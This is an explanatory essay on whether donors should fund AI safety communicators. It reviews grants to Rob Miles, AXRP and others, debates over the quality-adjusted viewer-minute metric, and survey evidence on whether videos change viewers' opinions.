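# Whether grantmakers should fund AI safety YouTubers, podcasts and explainers

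## Who pays AI safety communicators, and why?

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to stop advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Its main technical problem is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. A fairly small group of donors and foundations funds much of this work. Many of them have ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that looks for the ways of giving that do the most good. Most of their money goes to researchers and policy people, and a smaller part goes to communicators, who explain AI risk through videos, podcasts or writing.

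It is hard to tell whether that smaller part is well spent, because a video is several steps away from what the donor wants. Somebody has to watch it, understand it roughly correctly, and do something they would not otherwise have done, such as study the subject, change jobs or write to a legislator. Grantmakers call this chain a theory of change, and funders of communicators have had quite different ones.

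The longest record of grants to AI safety communicators comes from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a donor-supported fund that made small grants from 2017, mostly on AI risk in its later years. It gave more to Rob Miles, a YouTuber who explains alignment research, than to any other video maker. It also funded Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, a podcast of long interviews with researchers. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists $23,544 for twelve more episodes, or about $2,000 an episode for Filan's time, hosting, editing and transcription. It also lists $54,962, in Miles's name, for more fellows to write explainers at AISafety.info, a website that answers newcomers' questions about AI risk.

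In the same sixteen months the fund also awarded $50,000 for a general-audience book on the threat from advanced AI, $24,800 for outreach in France, and $100,000 for a video game about the "stop button problem", which is the difficulty of building a machine that will let people switch it off. These three grants, together with those for the podcast and the website, made up about 2 percent of the $13 million that the fund's managers recommended over the period.

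All of these were grants from a fund, which works differently from a regrant. Donors to a fund pool their money and let a committee choose what to support. One manager investigates each application, the others comment, and contested cases go to a vote. The LTFF's managers turned down about four in five of the 825 applications they handled between May 2023 and March 2024 (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024, *May 2023 to March 2024*). As a rule of thumb, they leaned towards funding a project when one manager was very excited and the rest were neutral, reasoning that they would find more big successes this way than by consensus, which tends to favour projects that are merely acceptable.

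That rule led the fund to approve a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that helps run AISafety.info and about a dozen similar projects. One manager strongly supported the grant, while two others who had looked closely thought it fell short of the fund's bar. Some of the doubters worried that people who first met AI safety through these sites might come away unimpressed with the whole field.

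A regrantor is a person to whom a donor or platform has given a budget to grant on their own judgement, without a vote. The best-known platform is Manifund. Its regrantors can only give the money away, not withdraw it, and they post their reasons on a public page where anyone can read and dispute them. Manifund staff say that their regrants come with more detail per grant than those of any other AI safety grantmaker. A regrant can also serve as a signal to other funders. Manifund staff think that early public comments by two regrantors probably helped Timaeus, a research group, raise more from a larger funder.

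The drawback of this arrangement is that nobody checks the regrantor beforehand. Ryan Kidd, who also co-directs the research training programme MATS, addressed this on one Manifund grant by publicly listing the conflicts of interest and paying only part of the sum, so that other donors could decide for themselves whether to give the rest.

### The grants to Rob Miles

The LTFF gave Miles $39,000 in 2019, $60,000 in 2020, $82,000 in 2022 and $121,575 in 2023, a total of about $303,000 excluding the separate grant for AISafety.info.

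In the application for the 2019 grant, quoted in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) report, Miles described the intended audience as intelligent, technically minded young people. Miles wanted them to know that AI safety was a real field and not science fiction, that it was full of hard open problems, and that it had jobs to fill. Miles also hoped to save researchers from explaining the basics, and to read enough along the way to become a researcher too. These aims were field-building (bringing people, skills and organisations into AI safety) and did not include persuading the general public.

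Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who wrote up the grant, built the case on that audience. Alignment, Habryka argued, is mostly a matter of computer science and only secondarily a moral or political position. Telling programmers and engineers about it therefore means telling them about a problem in their own profession, and this was a kind of outreach Habryka was happy to endorse. It helped that Miles did not divide machine-learning researchers into good ones and bad ones. (Habryka did not spell out why this matters, but the people on the wrong side of such a line would have been the very people the videos were meant to recruit.)

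Habryka also considered what Miles was trying to maximise, because a video maker who wants the largest possible audience will eventually trade accuracy for clicks. He thought Miles cared more about attracting future researchers than about audience size, and so kept the explanations simple and correct even when that meant fewer views. Miles also talked to researchers at places like DeepMind about which ideas needed better explanations, which made him less likely to make a mistake by acting alone.

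The last step in Habryka's reasoning was that Miles's skill was scarce. Plenty of people wrote explanatory prose about the long-term future, but Habryka knew of nobody else in that community who had put serious work into getting good at video. That made Miles's skill more valuable to others, and Miles was already helping other organisations make videos. Miles had earlier asked for money to make videos with RAISE, a project to build an online course in AI safety. Habryka publicly doubted that this was the best use of Miles's talent, but was confident enough in Miles to leave the decision to him.

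In 2019 Miles's videos averaged about 20,000 views. By the time of the Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020) report, they seemed to average about five times as many, usually more than 100,000. Habryka treated the second grant mostly as a renewal, but added that he would not be surprised if more than 15 percent of the people who discovered AI alignment in the past year had done so through Miles's channel, an argument he had not made for the first grant. Habryka also thought the channel was one of the best introductions available, but saw at least a 5 percent chance that the field's growth was harmful at that time.

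Anyone can check the view counts, which YouTube publishes, and the style of the videos, which present alignment as computer science and avoid tribal framing. Their accuracy is a matter of judgement, though Habryka knew the subject well enough to judge it. Zhang and colleagues later added that many technical researchers seemed content with how Miles had presented their ideas. This evidence is secondhand, but those researchers were the people best placed to complain. The claims about Miles's motives, and that nobody else had the skill, rest on what one well-connected manager happened to know.

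Habryka's 15 percent figure is a guess, though it looks firmer when people repeat it. He said the number "would not surprise me", which is weaker than an estimate because a person can be unsurprised by something they think is less likely than not. He cited no survey and admitted he was very uncertain about what level of engagement the views represented.

Even if the figure was right, it describes where people first came across the topic, and some of them would have found it somewhere else a few months later. A funder wants to know the counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened with the grant and what would have happened without it, and that could be much less than 15 percent of newcomers. But if the videos were the best introduction, they gave even the people who would have arrived anyway a clearer idea of the problem.

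By the fourth grant, the case for funding rested on Miles's track record. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a typical video got between 100,000 and 200,000 views, far fewer than the top technical YouTube channels get but more than almost any other technical outreach on AI safety. They also thought the work was cheap. Of the $121,575, $71,000 was a stipend for Miles, who could have earned substantially more elsewhere, and most of the rest was for contractors.

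They also counted it against the grant that the channel had put out no new video in the year before the assessment. The money would also pay for podcast appearances, private advice to researchers, an online community and the AISafety.info site. Linchuan Zhang, the main author, thought this other work was unlikely to be as valuable as the videos. The manager who had investigated the grant replied that even the lesser projects were significantly more valuable than the last few things the fund was paying for.

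That reply matters because the channel's past success is not enough to support the argument on its own. The average across all of Miles's work was excellent, but additional money in a year with no videos was going to fund something else. Miles did release one long video shortly before the write-up appeared, partly to explain why there had been so few.

### Three routes from an audience to a result

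The same fund paid both Miles and Filan, but the reasons it gave have little in common. Communication can introduce people to AI safety, move them to act, or inform people who already work in the field.

Miles's videos are an example of the first route. YouTube shows them to people who weren't looking for them, and according to Habryka, a few of those people eventually become researchers. AXRP is an example of the third. Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF at the time, had found that researchers' talks sometimes explained their work better than their papers did. Bergal also thought that informal conversation reveals why researchers did the work and how confident they are in it. Bergal and colleagues note that published work often leaves this out. An audience of a few thousand could be enough for that purpose if it included the right people. Filan had submitted survey data on how people rated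 the show against other resources, but Bergal did not look at it closely, having listened to several episodes and more or less decided already.

Written explainers fall between the two. AISafety.info mostly reaches readers who are already curious, perhaps after watching a video, and gives them a next step. Documentaries and short clips suit the second route, moving people to act, if they include a call to action that asks the audience to do something specific, such as email a legislator or apply for career advice.

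But a work's format does not determine how it has its effect. Michaël Trazzi, a film-maker and former machine-learning engineer, made a documentary with about $13,500 of contractors' work, $4,500 of it covered by Manifund and a private donor. It drew a modest 87,000 views, but Trazzi thought its main effect was on Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. A couple of weeks after it came out, Hassabis said he would pause AI development if everyone else did too. Trazzi had by then heard from many friends at DeepMind who had seen the film, and he inferred that it had circulated inside the company and put pressure on Hassabis, or had at least led a journalist to ask him about a pause.

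Trazzi may be right, but the evidence is the order of events and some messages from friends, and journalists had other reasons to ask the head of an AI company about a pause. If he is right, almost all the value came from a handful of viewers, and the other 87,000 added very little.

### What regrantors wrote

Regrantors on Manifund have mostly justified these grants by the value of reaching the general public. The clearest case is Marcus Abramovitch, who runs a crypto trading fund and gives to both animal welfare and AI safety. He put $5,000 into *Making God*, a documentary on AI risk for a general audience, and wrote that communication to the masses seemed "the most high value neglected thing". The film was fairly expensive, but it could get families talking over dinner about questions usually discussed on LessWrong, a forum for people who already know the subject well.

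Abramovitch also gave $7,500 to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, wanting far more press coverage of AI and having heard others praise its reporters. Abramovitch, who admitted to having done few calculations, worried that Tarbell wanted to grow extremely fast and had not been very cost-effective in doing so.

A third grant helped someone leave AI safety communication, although the donor rated that work very highly. Abramovitch gave $20,000 to start a YouTube channel about progress studies, the study of how societies advance. Its founder was then writing scripts for a fast-growing AI safety channel, and the new project would take him away from it. Good scriptwriters are scarce in much the way Habryka said Miles was. Abramovitch listed the founder's departure as a reservation but made the grant anyway, on the principle that people should generally work on what they want to work on.

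Abramovitch had no general dislike of outreach but publicly objected to a grant for short videos. In August 2025 Trazzi asked for $40,000 to post one to three clips a day on TikTok and YouTube for twenty weeks. The clips would be cut from interviews with people such as Geoffrey Hinton and Sam Altman. Manifund's *Grow an AI safety TikTok channel to reach tens of millions* gives the goal as 6.5 to 10 million views by the end of the year, largely from young people who never watch long videos.

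Abramovitch asked whether this was really full-time work at a rate of $100,000 a year, and whether Trazzi would stop posting if the money ran out. Trazzi answered that finding the clips took five or six hours of listening a day, and editing them took another two or three. An earlier documentary, about California's AI safety bill SB 1047, had taken eight or nine months, and Trazzi had been paid for only two of them. Trazzi considered that a mistake and did not intend to repeat it.

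This did not satisfy Abramovitch, who argued mainly that a funder should consider what it would cost to get the same thing from somebody else, as well as impact per dollar. Abramovitch thought that college students or people in poorer countries could deliver four to five times the impact for the money, and that nobody doing nonprofit work should expect to earn the most they could get elsewhere. Another commenter calculated that the request came to between $100 and $300 a clip and called it weirdly expensive.

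Trazzi replied that a cheap replacement would still need months to find an audience, might never find one, and would have to understand both AI and short-form editing, a combination Trazzi had rarely come across. Drew Spartz, who gave the project a total of $2,000 according to Manifund, agreed. Spartz argued that building a following on YouTube normally takes years, and that Trazzi was among the five most knowledgeable of roughly a hundred people Spartz had talked to who were interested in this kind of work. Spartz added that a video slightly better than its rivals can get ten times their views, so hiring someone cheaper but slightly worse may not save money.

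The disagreement depends on whether clipping interviews is a rare skill, and neither side had much evidence. Abramovitch had not tried to hire the students, and Spartz was backing a project that already had money in it. The early results favoured Trazzi, with 2.6 million views in the first two weeks against a best-case plan of about one million. Nearly half of those views came from a single clip of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, which supports the claim that a few hits bring in most of the views, but luck may also have played a part.

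Chen gave a small sum but declined to settle the argument. Chen wrote that Manifund exists to let many experiments go ahead, led by the people keenest on them, and that there need not be one right answer about cost-effectiveness. Chen suspected that EA should pay people more, and was happy to treat the money as a late reward for the SB 1047 film. Abramovitch thought a donor should not do that without first investigating the film. Chen's own concern was whether someone who only selects other people's words can shape what an audience believes.

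Neel Nanda, an alignment researcher, asked what messages and calls to action the clips would carry. Another commenter had noticed that some of the most-watched clips barely touched on AI safety and that none asked the viewer to do anything. Trazzi described a funnel in which clips saying generally that AI is a big deal would draw people in, clips partly about safety would follow, and the most engaged viewers would reach the pinned videos and a link to a site with next steps.

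Trazzi reported 600,000 views for a clip of Altman on the privacy of chat logs, but 55,000 for one of the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo explaining how AI progress might suddenly accelerate. Habryka had praised Miles for refusing to trade substance for views. That trade may be sensible if the goal is public awareness, but then the reasons for funding Miles do not apply, and a donor needs separate grounds for thinking that people who watch the popular clips ever become more deeply involved in AI safety.

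Abramovitch later looked for better evidence, first giving $5,000 to a project on measuring the cost-effectiveness of AI safety content and then working with Chen on their own estimate. That estimate, *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers*, compares channels by minutes watched per dollar, adjusted for quality.

### Where the money comes from now

The LTFF announced its closure in August 2026. Miles lost an early, significant funder, and would-be communicators lost one that accepted applications from individuals and often published the reasons for its decisions. The fund was always less independent of the big foundations than its small grants suggested. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, supplied about 45 percent of its money in 2022, as Bergal and colleagues report, and then offered to match small donors' gifts two to one, up to $3.5 million, while the fund tried to become more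 independent. A good part of the LTFF money that reached YouTubers and podcasters therefore came from a single large donor, although other people chose the recipients.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, pays communicators more directly. It gave $20,000 to Trazzi's SB 1047 documentary and set up the Digital Media Accelerator, a programme for online creators. Most of the documentary's $143,000 budget came through Manifund. Trazzi's TikTok work also moved to other funders. Partway through the appeal, Trazzi cut the target from $40,000 to $29,700, explaining that money from outside Manifund would pay for the work once the first budget ran out.

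Some support comes as training and desk space. A fellowship for creators was planned at Mox, an AI safety incubator and EA community space. In an appeal published by Manifund, Mox asked for $450,000 to stay open through 2026, and up to $1.2 million for building improvements, more events and new fellowships.

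## How do funders measure what a dollar of video buys?

Videos have been some of Manifund's most popular projects, and by 2025 Austin Chen of Manifund was thinking of funding more of them. Chen wanted a better idea of what the money achieved, and said so in introducing Manifund's edition of *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers* that September. Abramovitch, who wrote the body of it, gave it the subtitle *Early work on ”GiveWell for AI Safety*, after a charity evaluator that posts its spreadsheets so that donors can change the assumptions. People who compare health charities can ask what each one pays for an extra year of healthy life. AI safety has no such unit, so Abramovitch proposed one for video, the quality-adjusted viewer-minute (QAVM):

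QAVM per dollar = (views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm) ÷ cost

The first three terms give plain viewer-minutes (VM). A script collected the views and lengths of videos from YouTube. Unless a creator sent real data, Abramovitch assumed that people watch 33 percent of a video on average. That seems about right for videos of ordinary length but much too high for podcasts, since Trazzi's most-viewed podcasts averaged 12 percent.

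The three Qs are the donor's own judgements. Qa rates the audience, where 1 is a person picked at random from the whole world. Most values should fall between 1 and 10, though an audience of only the US president might deserve a billion. Qf, for fidelity, covers how well a message gets across and how much it matters. A minute of an average Rob Miles video scores 1, so a donor who values four minutes of another video as much as one minute of Miles's gives that video 1/4. The usual range is 0.01 to 10. Qm measures how well the message agrees with the donor's views, from −1 to 1. A donor who most wants viewers to change careers, and values "pause AI" half as much, gives a pause video 0.5 and a video urging faster AI development −1.

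A commenter, William Kiely, estimated the viewer-minutes (VM) per dollar for *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute short film about superintelligence. Kiely assumed that its 507,000 viewers watched a third of the film on average, which gives 4.56 million minutes. Kiely didn't know the budget, so the estimate uses the film's $20,000 prize as the cost and comes to 228 VM per dollar. A donor who scored the audience at 4, the fidelity at 0.5 and the message at 1 would double that to 456 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes (QAVM) per dollar.

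Cost includes the creators' time at a market rate, even if they weren't paid, because they could have been doing something else. Advertising and sponsorship income is then subtracted. For the Cognitive Revolution, an interview podcast, Abramovitch counted $750,000 of costs over two years and $500,000 of revenue, for a net cost of $250,000. The formula divides by net cost, so the score rises sharply as revenue approaches costs. If the show had earned $740,000 from the same audience, its score would have been 25 times higher, and at $750,000 the formula would have divided by zero. Abramovitch admitted that the case somewhat breaks the formula, which also doesn't address whether such a show needs a grant.

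### What the channels scored

By this measure, good channels produced 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar, or two and a half to five hours. Well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes and channels that earned money did best.

Abramovitch compared this with buying attention directly. Paying people the average world wage of about $6 an hour to watch would buy 10 VM per dollar. Promoting a video on YouTube costs about three cents for 15 seconds, or 8 VM per dollar. A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement cost $8 million and reached 120 million Americans, which also comes to about 8 VM per dollar, or 24 QAVM if an American viewer counts as three average people. None of these prices includes the cost of producing the video or advertisement.

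The gap is smaller than it looks, because the channels' figure includes quality scores and most of the others don't. Abramovitch gave every channel an audience score of at least 2 because its viewers had internet access and free time. Chen thought a random human was too low a baseline and suggested a random American. Abramovitch had used income as a rough guide to audience quality, and by that measure the average American counts as about seven average people. With an American baseline, 150 to 300 QAVM becomes 21 to 43. The Super Bowl's threefold adjustment also looks low, since a factor of seven would put the advertisement above 50 on the original scale.

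Comparing plain minutes is fairer, and the channels still do better than paid promotion. Even the lowest estimate for Miles is 32 VM per dollar, four times what YouTube promotion buys. Neel Nanda also doubted that advertisements reach an equally good audience, since the people who see them never chose to watch. Funding a decent channel is therefore almost certainly better than buying the same attention through ads, though it is much harder to rank the channels against each other.

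Rational Animations, a studio that makes animated explainers, had spent $4,395,132, more than all the other channels combined. (Abramovitch's first estimate, based on known grants, was about $3.5 million.) It had the most views on the list but ranked eighth per dollar, with or without the quality scores. AI in Context, a channel run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, spent $126,000 on one video about *AI 2027*, a scenario of how superintelligence might arrive. About $51,000 of that was direct spending and the rest was staff time. Chen had expected cheap, quick videos to do best, and was surprised that one costing over $100,000 did so well when other channels spent $10,000 to $20,000.

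This comparison sets all of one studio's videos against a single hit from another. Nick Laing, a commenter who loved Rational Animations, was still "gobsmacked" by its budget. He said he would probably rather fund AI in Context if it could keep making videos a tenth as good for $100,000 each, though nobody knew yet whether it could.

### Rob Miles, from 32 minutes per dollar to 475

*How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers* credited Miles with 31.6 million viewer-minutes at a cost of $1 million, or about 32 viewer-minutes per dollar. Miles replied that both numbers were wrong. YouTube's records showed 46.4 million minutes for his channel. Most of his audience had also seen him on Computerphile, a popular computer science channel where he has appeared for years. A similar script, run on those videos, counted another 97 million minutes, or 75 million excluding the earliest videos, which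 he made before he had any funding.

The $1 million was Abramovitch's guess at ten years of work at $100,000 a year. Miles had actually received about $303,000 from the LTFF.

| Minutes counted | VM per dollar at $1 million | VM per dollar at $303,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 31.6 million (original estimate) | 32 | 104 |
| 46.4 million (his channel, from YouTube's records) | 46 | 153 |
| 121 million (with later Computerphile videos) | 121 | 400 |
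| 144 million (with all Computerphile videos on AI) | 144 | 474 |

A million dollars is roughly what it cost the world to have Miles make videos for a decade, so it is the right figure for judging whether that was a good use of a talented person. Abramovitch also preferred it for a practical reason. Creators could otherwise improve their scores by not paying themselves, and few of them will work unpaid forever. A donor may reasonably care more about the $303,000 the fund spent, but comparing that with all 144 million minutes credits the fund with videos Miles made before it had given him anything.

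Even $303,000 overstates what the videos cost, because the grants also paid for other field-building projects, as Caleb Parikh of EA Funds pointed out. If a third of the money went to those projects, the 400 becomes 600. But somebody else paid to film the Computerphile videos and had already built their audience. This arrangement does save a funder money, but it requires a channel like Computerphile to be willing to host the next communicator.

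The quality scores can still outweigh the rest of the calculation. Miles's overall multiplier was about 12, which turned 32 unadjusted minutes into 380 adjusted ones. Laing thought 12 was too high, while Abramovitch thought it should probably be higher, partly because so many people had named Miles when asked about AI safety YouTubers.

### Is the hundredth minute worth as much as the first?

The formula assumes that, other things being equal, a video's value is proportional to the total minutes people spend watching it. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, said he would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one. The formula ranks the hour-long video higher, because it gets 240 million minutes of viewing and the short one gets 200 million. Kaufman concluded that short videos scored poorly because of the choice of metric, and that this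 was not really a finding.

Abramovitch wasn't sure about that trade, but was fairly confident that 5 or 6 million people watching for an hour would beat 100 million watching for two minutes. If every minute counted equally, as in the strict formula, 3.3 million would be enough, so Abramovitch also discounts later minutes, though only mildly. Michael Dickens, who reworked the numbers in the comments, suggested valuing a view by the logarithm of the minutes watched. An hour is then worth about six times as much as two minutes, rather than thirty, and it would take 17 million people watching for an hour to match the 100 million.

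There is little evidence about which curve is right. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel AI Species, proposed looking at what advertisers pay, since they care about influence. Views of short clips earn 10 to 100 times less than views of long videos, which suggests that length is worth paying for. But Spartz's own 40-minute video made about $7 per thousand views and his 10-minute one made $4, so four times the length earned less than twice as much. Spartz attributed the difference to how YouTube places advertisements. Advertisers also want sales, and a clip might help in ways they wouldn't pay for. Matt Brooks argued that hardly anyone acts on a single video of any length, and that a clip's real value is that the platform then shows the viewer more of the same.

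Dickens also ranked the channels by views per dollar, which ignores length, and by a geometric mean that gives views and minutes equal weight. A channel with average views and average minutes per dollar would score 1 on the second measure.

| Channel | Views per dollar | Views and minutes combined |
|---|---|---|
| Trazzi's TikTok clips | 217 | 0.85 |
| AI in Context | 36 | 1.55 |
| AI Species | 35 | 1.52 |
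| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 1.02 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 0.46 |
| Rob Miles | 7 | 0.21 |
| The Inside View (Trazzi's YouTube channel) | 7 | 0.27 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 0.16 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 0.06 |

Trazzi's clips, which had scored only 18 VM per dollar, move to the top of the table. AI in Context and AI Species do well on both measures, which is probably the most useful finding in the table. The Future of Life Institute's ranking is a mistake. Trazzi noticed that the 17 million views were for the institute's whole channel, including three popular videos about autonomous weapons and nuclear war, while the $500,000 cost seemed to be for the podcast alone. The podcast had about a million views, or 2 per dollar.

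Trazzi had a bigger complaint about his own entry. Abramovitch had asked him for minutes watched, received only view counts, and estimated the minutes. Trazzi said the request came on the day of publication, when he was away from his computer, and that TikTok makes watch time hard to extract. The true figure was 4.15 million minutes, roughly nine times the estimate. Trazzi also wanted to count only the four weeks he had worked under the Manifund grant, at $2,000 a week. Abramovitch counted thirteen weeks, for a cost of $26,000, because the clips went back that far and other creators' unpaid time had all been counted. I think Abramovitch's cost and Trazzi's minutes are the right figures to use, which gives 160 VM per dollar.

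Abramovitch gave the clips a quality score of 0.1, which makes them worth 16 QAVM per dollar, and Trazzi gave them 1, which makes them worth 160. Trazzi had first given them 2, with fidelity at 0.9, but he halved the quality score after Nanda objected that people on TikTok are mostly scrolling past and he agreed. By TikTok's count, 15.5 percent of the 1.4 million views of his most popular clip lasted to the end, and about 11,000 people followed the account. Counting views treats people who scrolled past the same as those who stayed, and neither views nor minutes are enough on their own to measure the value of short clips.

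### What the next dollar buys

All these figures are averages over past spending. A funder needs to know what the next dollar will buy (the marginal cost-effectiveness), and Abramovitch acknowledged that this was the better question.

AI in Context soon showed how far apart the two can be. Messinger (2025), in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context’s First Two Videos*, gave figures for the *AI 2027* video and for its successor, about the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Chana Messinger, who runs the video programme, put the total cost at about $160,000 for the first and $174,000 for the second. They drew 1.4 million and 419,000 hours of viewing, at $0.11 and $0.39 an hour, or roughly 550 and 150 VM per dollar. The same team spent slightly more and got less than a third as much. That is still a very good result, but a donor who had extrapolated from the first video would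 have been badly disappointed. (The first video's cost had also risen from $126,000 since September, apparently because of different assumptions about staff time.)

The averages also leave out channels that failed to find an audience. Jamie Harris, commenting as a grantmaker at the EA Infrastructure Fund, said that anyone judging video as a whole would have to count the failed efforts. If a funder backs four new channels at equal cost, and one reaches 200 QAVM per dollar while the others reach almost nobody, the funder gets about 50 QAVM per dollar overall. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* used an average of about 120 VM per dollar to argue for training twenty emerging creators, but that average came from channels that had already found an audience, and most new channels don't.

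Liron Shapira, who hosts Doom Debates, thought the estimate was unfair to young channels. His show came last in all of Dickens's rankings, but Shapira hoped it would keep growing exponentially, and argued that the same method would have given Nvidia a low score in its first year. Dickens agreed that most of the show's expected value came from the chance of it growing rapidly. Abramovitch replied that every creator would have a story about future growth, and that counting those stories would introduce a lot of bias. Abramovitch thought it was fairer to measure what had happened, make small grants, and scale up the ones that worked.

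Messinger's team expected its first video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views, but it got 8.9 million. So Abramovitch is right to distrust forecasts, even modest ones from a channel's own team. Past results would not have helped either, because the channel had none. As a compromise, Dickens sensibly suggested fitting a growth curve to each channel's views and trusting the result more when the channel has published many videos. A funder who does this has to count the likely flops along with the likely hits.

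### Podcasts and written explainers

YouTube data covers only part of a podcast's audience. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the Cognitive Revolution, told Abramovitch that he got more engagement from audio, where data is harder to get. Some shows also pay to promote their episodes. Abramovitch was willing to treat that spending like any other cost, but Trazzi pointed out that if nearly all the views are paid for, the score mostly measures the price of advertising. He suggested checking the likes, since 50 likes on 20,000 views is far below normal.

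Minutes are a poor measure of the value of a podcast aimed at researchers, such as AXRP. If 2,000 people each listened for an hour to one of its $2,000 episodes, the episode would get 60 VM per dollar. That is unimpressive for a general audience but excellent if many of the listeners work on alignment. A funder would learn more from surveying listeners than from counting minutes more accurately.

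Time is an even worse measure for written explainers, because a reader who finds a clear answer in two minutes has done better than one who needed ten. Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, which places articles about AI risk in newspapers and magazines, nevertheless tried to convert reading into minutes. He allowed 57 seconds for a short article and 123 for a long one and got 254 minutes per dollar before any quality adjustment, but warned that his readership numbers came mostly from circulation figures and were probably too high. Abramovitch planned to give reading more weight than watching because it takes more effort. The right weight is very uncertain. Messinger thought an hour of video could be worth anywhere from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. She wrote that even at the bottom of that range, the videos cost less per adjusted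 hour than many programmes the organisation considers worthwhile.

### What funders have used since

Abramovitch kept adding entries to the spreadsheet for a few weeks, including one for *Writing Doom*, and planned to extend the method to podcasts, books and articles, and eventually to research and policy work. The separate measurement project that Abramovitch had backed raised about $6,000 in all on Manifund, but by January 2026 the person behind it was working in technical governance.

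Within days, Trazzi proposed a different formula in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025). It multiplies views, rather than minutes, by the three quality scores, the number of successful calls to action per view, and two new scores for neglectedness and originality. This is closer to what donors want, especially if the goal is emails to legislators. But a video with no successful call to action scores zero, even if it leads someone toward a new career, and Trazzi conceded that this was short-sighted. He would rather compare podcasts with podcasts and clips with clips, then look for the stage that loses the most potential recruits. That helps a funder choose between two podcasts, but not between a podcast and a TikTok account.

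In practice, people have gone back to simpler numbers. Akshyae Singh, who with Chen founded the Frame Fellowship for AI safety creators, wrote a Manifund proposal that promised 11 to 14 million views for $55,000, or about $4 to $5 per thousand views. Singh (2026), in *the quest to find the next big communicators in ai safety*, reported that the fellowship's first eleven fellows had made more than 260 pieces in eight weeks, with an estimated 7 million views, and that 60 percent of the fellows had since received funding or contracts. Follow-on funding is a useful sign that other people think well of the fellows, though some of those people may have been looking at the same view counts.

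In September, a commenter called lilly pointed out that a year of healthy life is valuable in itself, whereas a viewer-minute is more like a bednet handed out, which matters only if it prevents malaria. Messinger's programme has some of the best viewing data in the field, but in January 2026 she said they had not yet settled on an end metric and so did not know how much impact they were having.

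## Do viewers change their minds, careers or behaviour?

A change of opinion is the easiest effect of a video to measure, because researchers can question viewers just before and just after they watch. Career changes usually take years, and by then it is hard to say what caused them.

### Opinion

The Existential Risk Observatory began measuring opinion in December 2022. Alexia Georgiadis ran ten surveys, each with 50 American or Dutch adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants listed the events they thought could cause human extinction in the next century, read an article or watched a video about AI risk, then made the list again. On average, 40 percent ranked AI higher on the second list or added it. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. In April 2023 the Observatory repeated the exercise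 with 350 Americans and seven articles and videos, and about 30 to 52 percent moved AI up.

None of these surveys had a control group of people who answered the same questions twice but watched something unrelated in between. Some people will give a slightly different list the second time whatever they have watched. The Observatory counted those who moved AI up towards the 40 percent but subtracted nothing for those who moved it down, so random changes could only raise the figure. Participants who had just read about AI wiping out humanity could also guess which answer the researchers wanted.

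Barten, the Observatory's founder, puts its average lasting conversion rate at 22 percent, which he describes as the share of people who changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk. That description is generous, since people who only moved AI from third place to second also counted. The word "lasting" is also doubtful, because Georgiadis did not measure how long the effect lasted, but cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. Half of what the surveys found immediately after viewing is a little over 20 percent, so the 22 percent may well come from applying that earlier finding.

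Barten's total of 1.8 million people converted implies an audience of about 8 million, mostly estimated from circulation figures. Circulation includes everyone who gets the newspaper, even those who never read the article on AI. If only one in five read it, the 1.8 million falls to 360,000, and the 254 minutes per dollar falls to about 51. Unlike most newspaper readers, the survey participants were also paid to read to the end.

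Public awareness of AI as an extinction risk was rising anyway. In December 2022, 6.9 percent of the Existential Risk Observatory's participants named AI as an extinction risk before they were shown anything, and by April 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, 12.3 percent did. A later Observatory survey of 300 people on Prolific found 24 percent. Prolific's users are more liberal and better educated than the American public, so the level is less reliable than the trend. The Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* tentatively attributes the latest rise to faster AI progress and a summer of widely covered rogue AI incidents. YouTubers and podcasters may have contributed to the rise, but the trend alone doesn't show how much.

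A randomised experiment with a control group avoids most of these problems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three such experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity, while the control group saw none. The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale the effect was weaker, and it was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. This is good evidence of a small immediate effect. The experiments did not test half-hour videos, which might well have a larger effect than five headlines.

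Longer texts have changed some opinions. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards the readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The results were inconclusive on whether the excerpts changed their belief that humans might lose control of AI, which is the belief that many AI safety communicators most want to spread.

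The finding on society is the more solid of the two, because the readers answered the same question both times, whereas the questions on safety testing changed. Hou and colleagues measured how these 97 people changed without comparing them with anyone else. But they had randomly assigned another 718 people to read neutral explainers about AI, and they have published the data, so somebody could make the comparison in an afternoon.

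Newcomers seem to be the easiest to persuade. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

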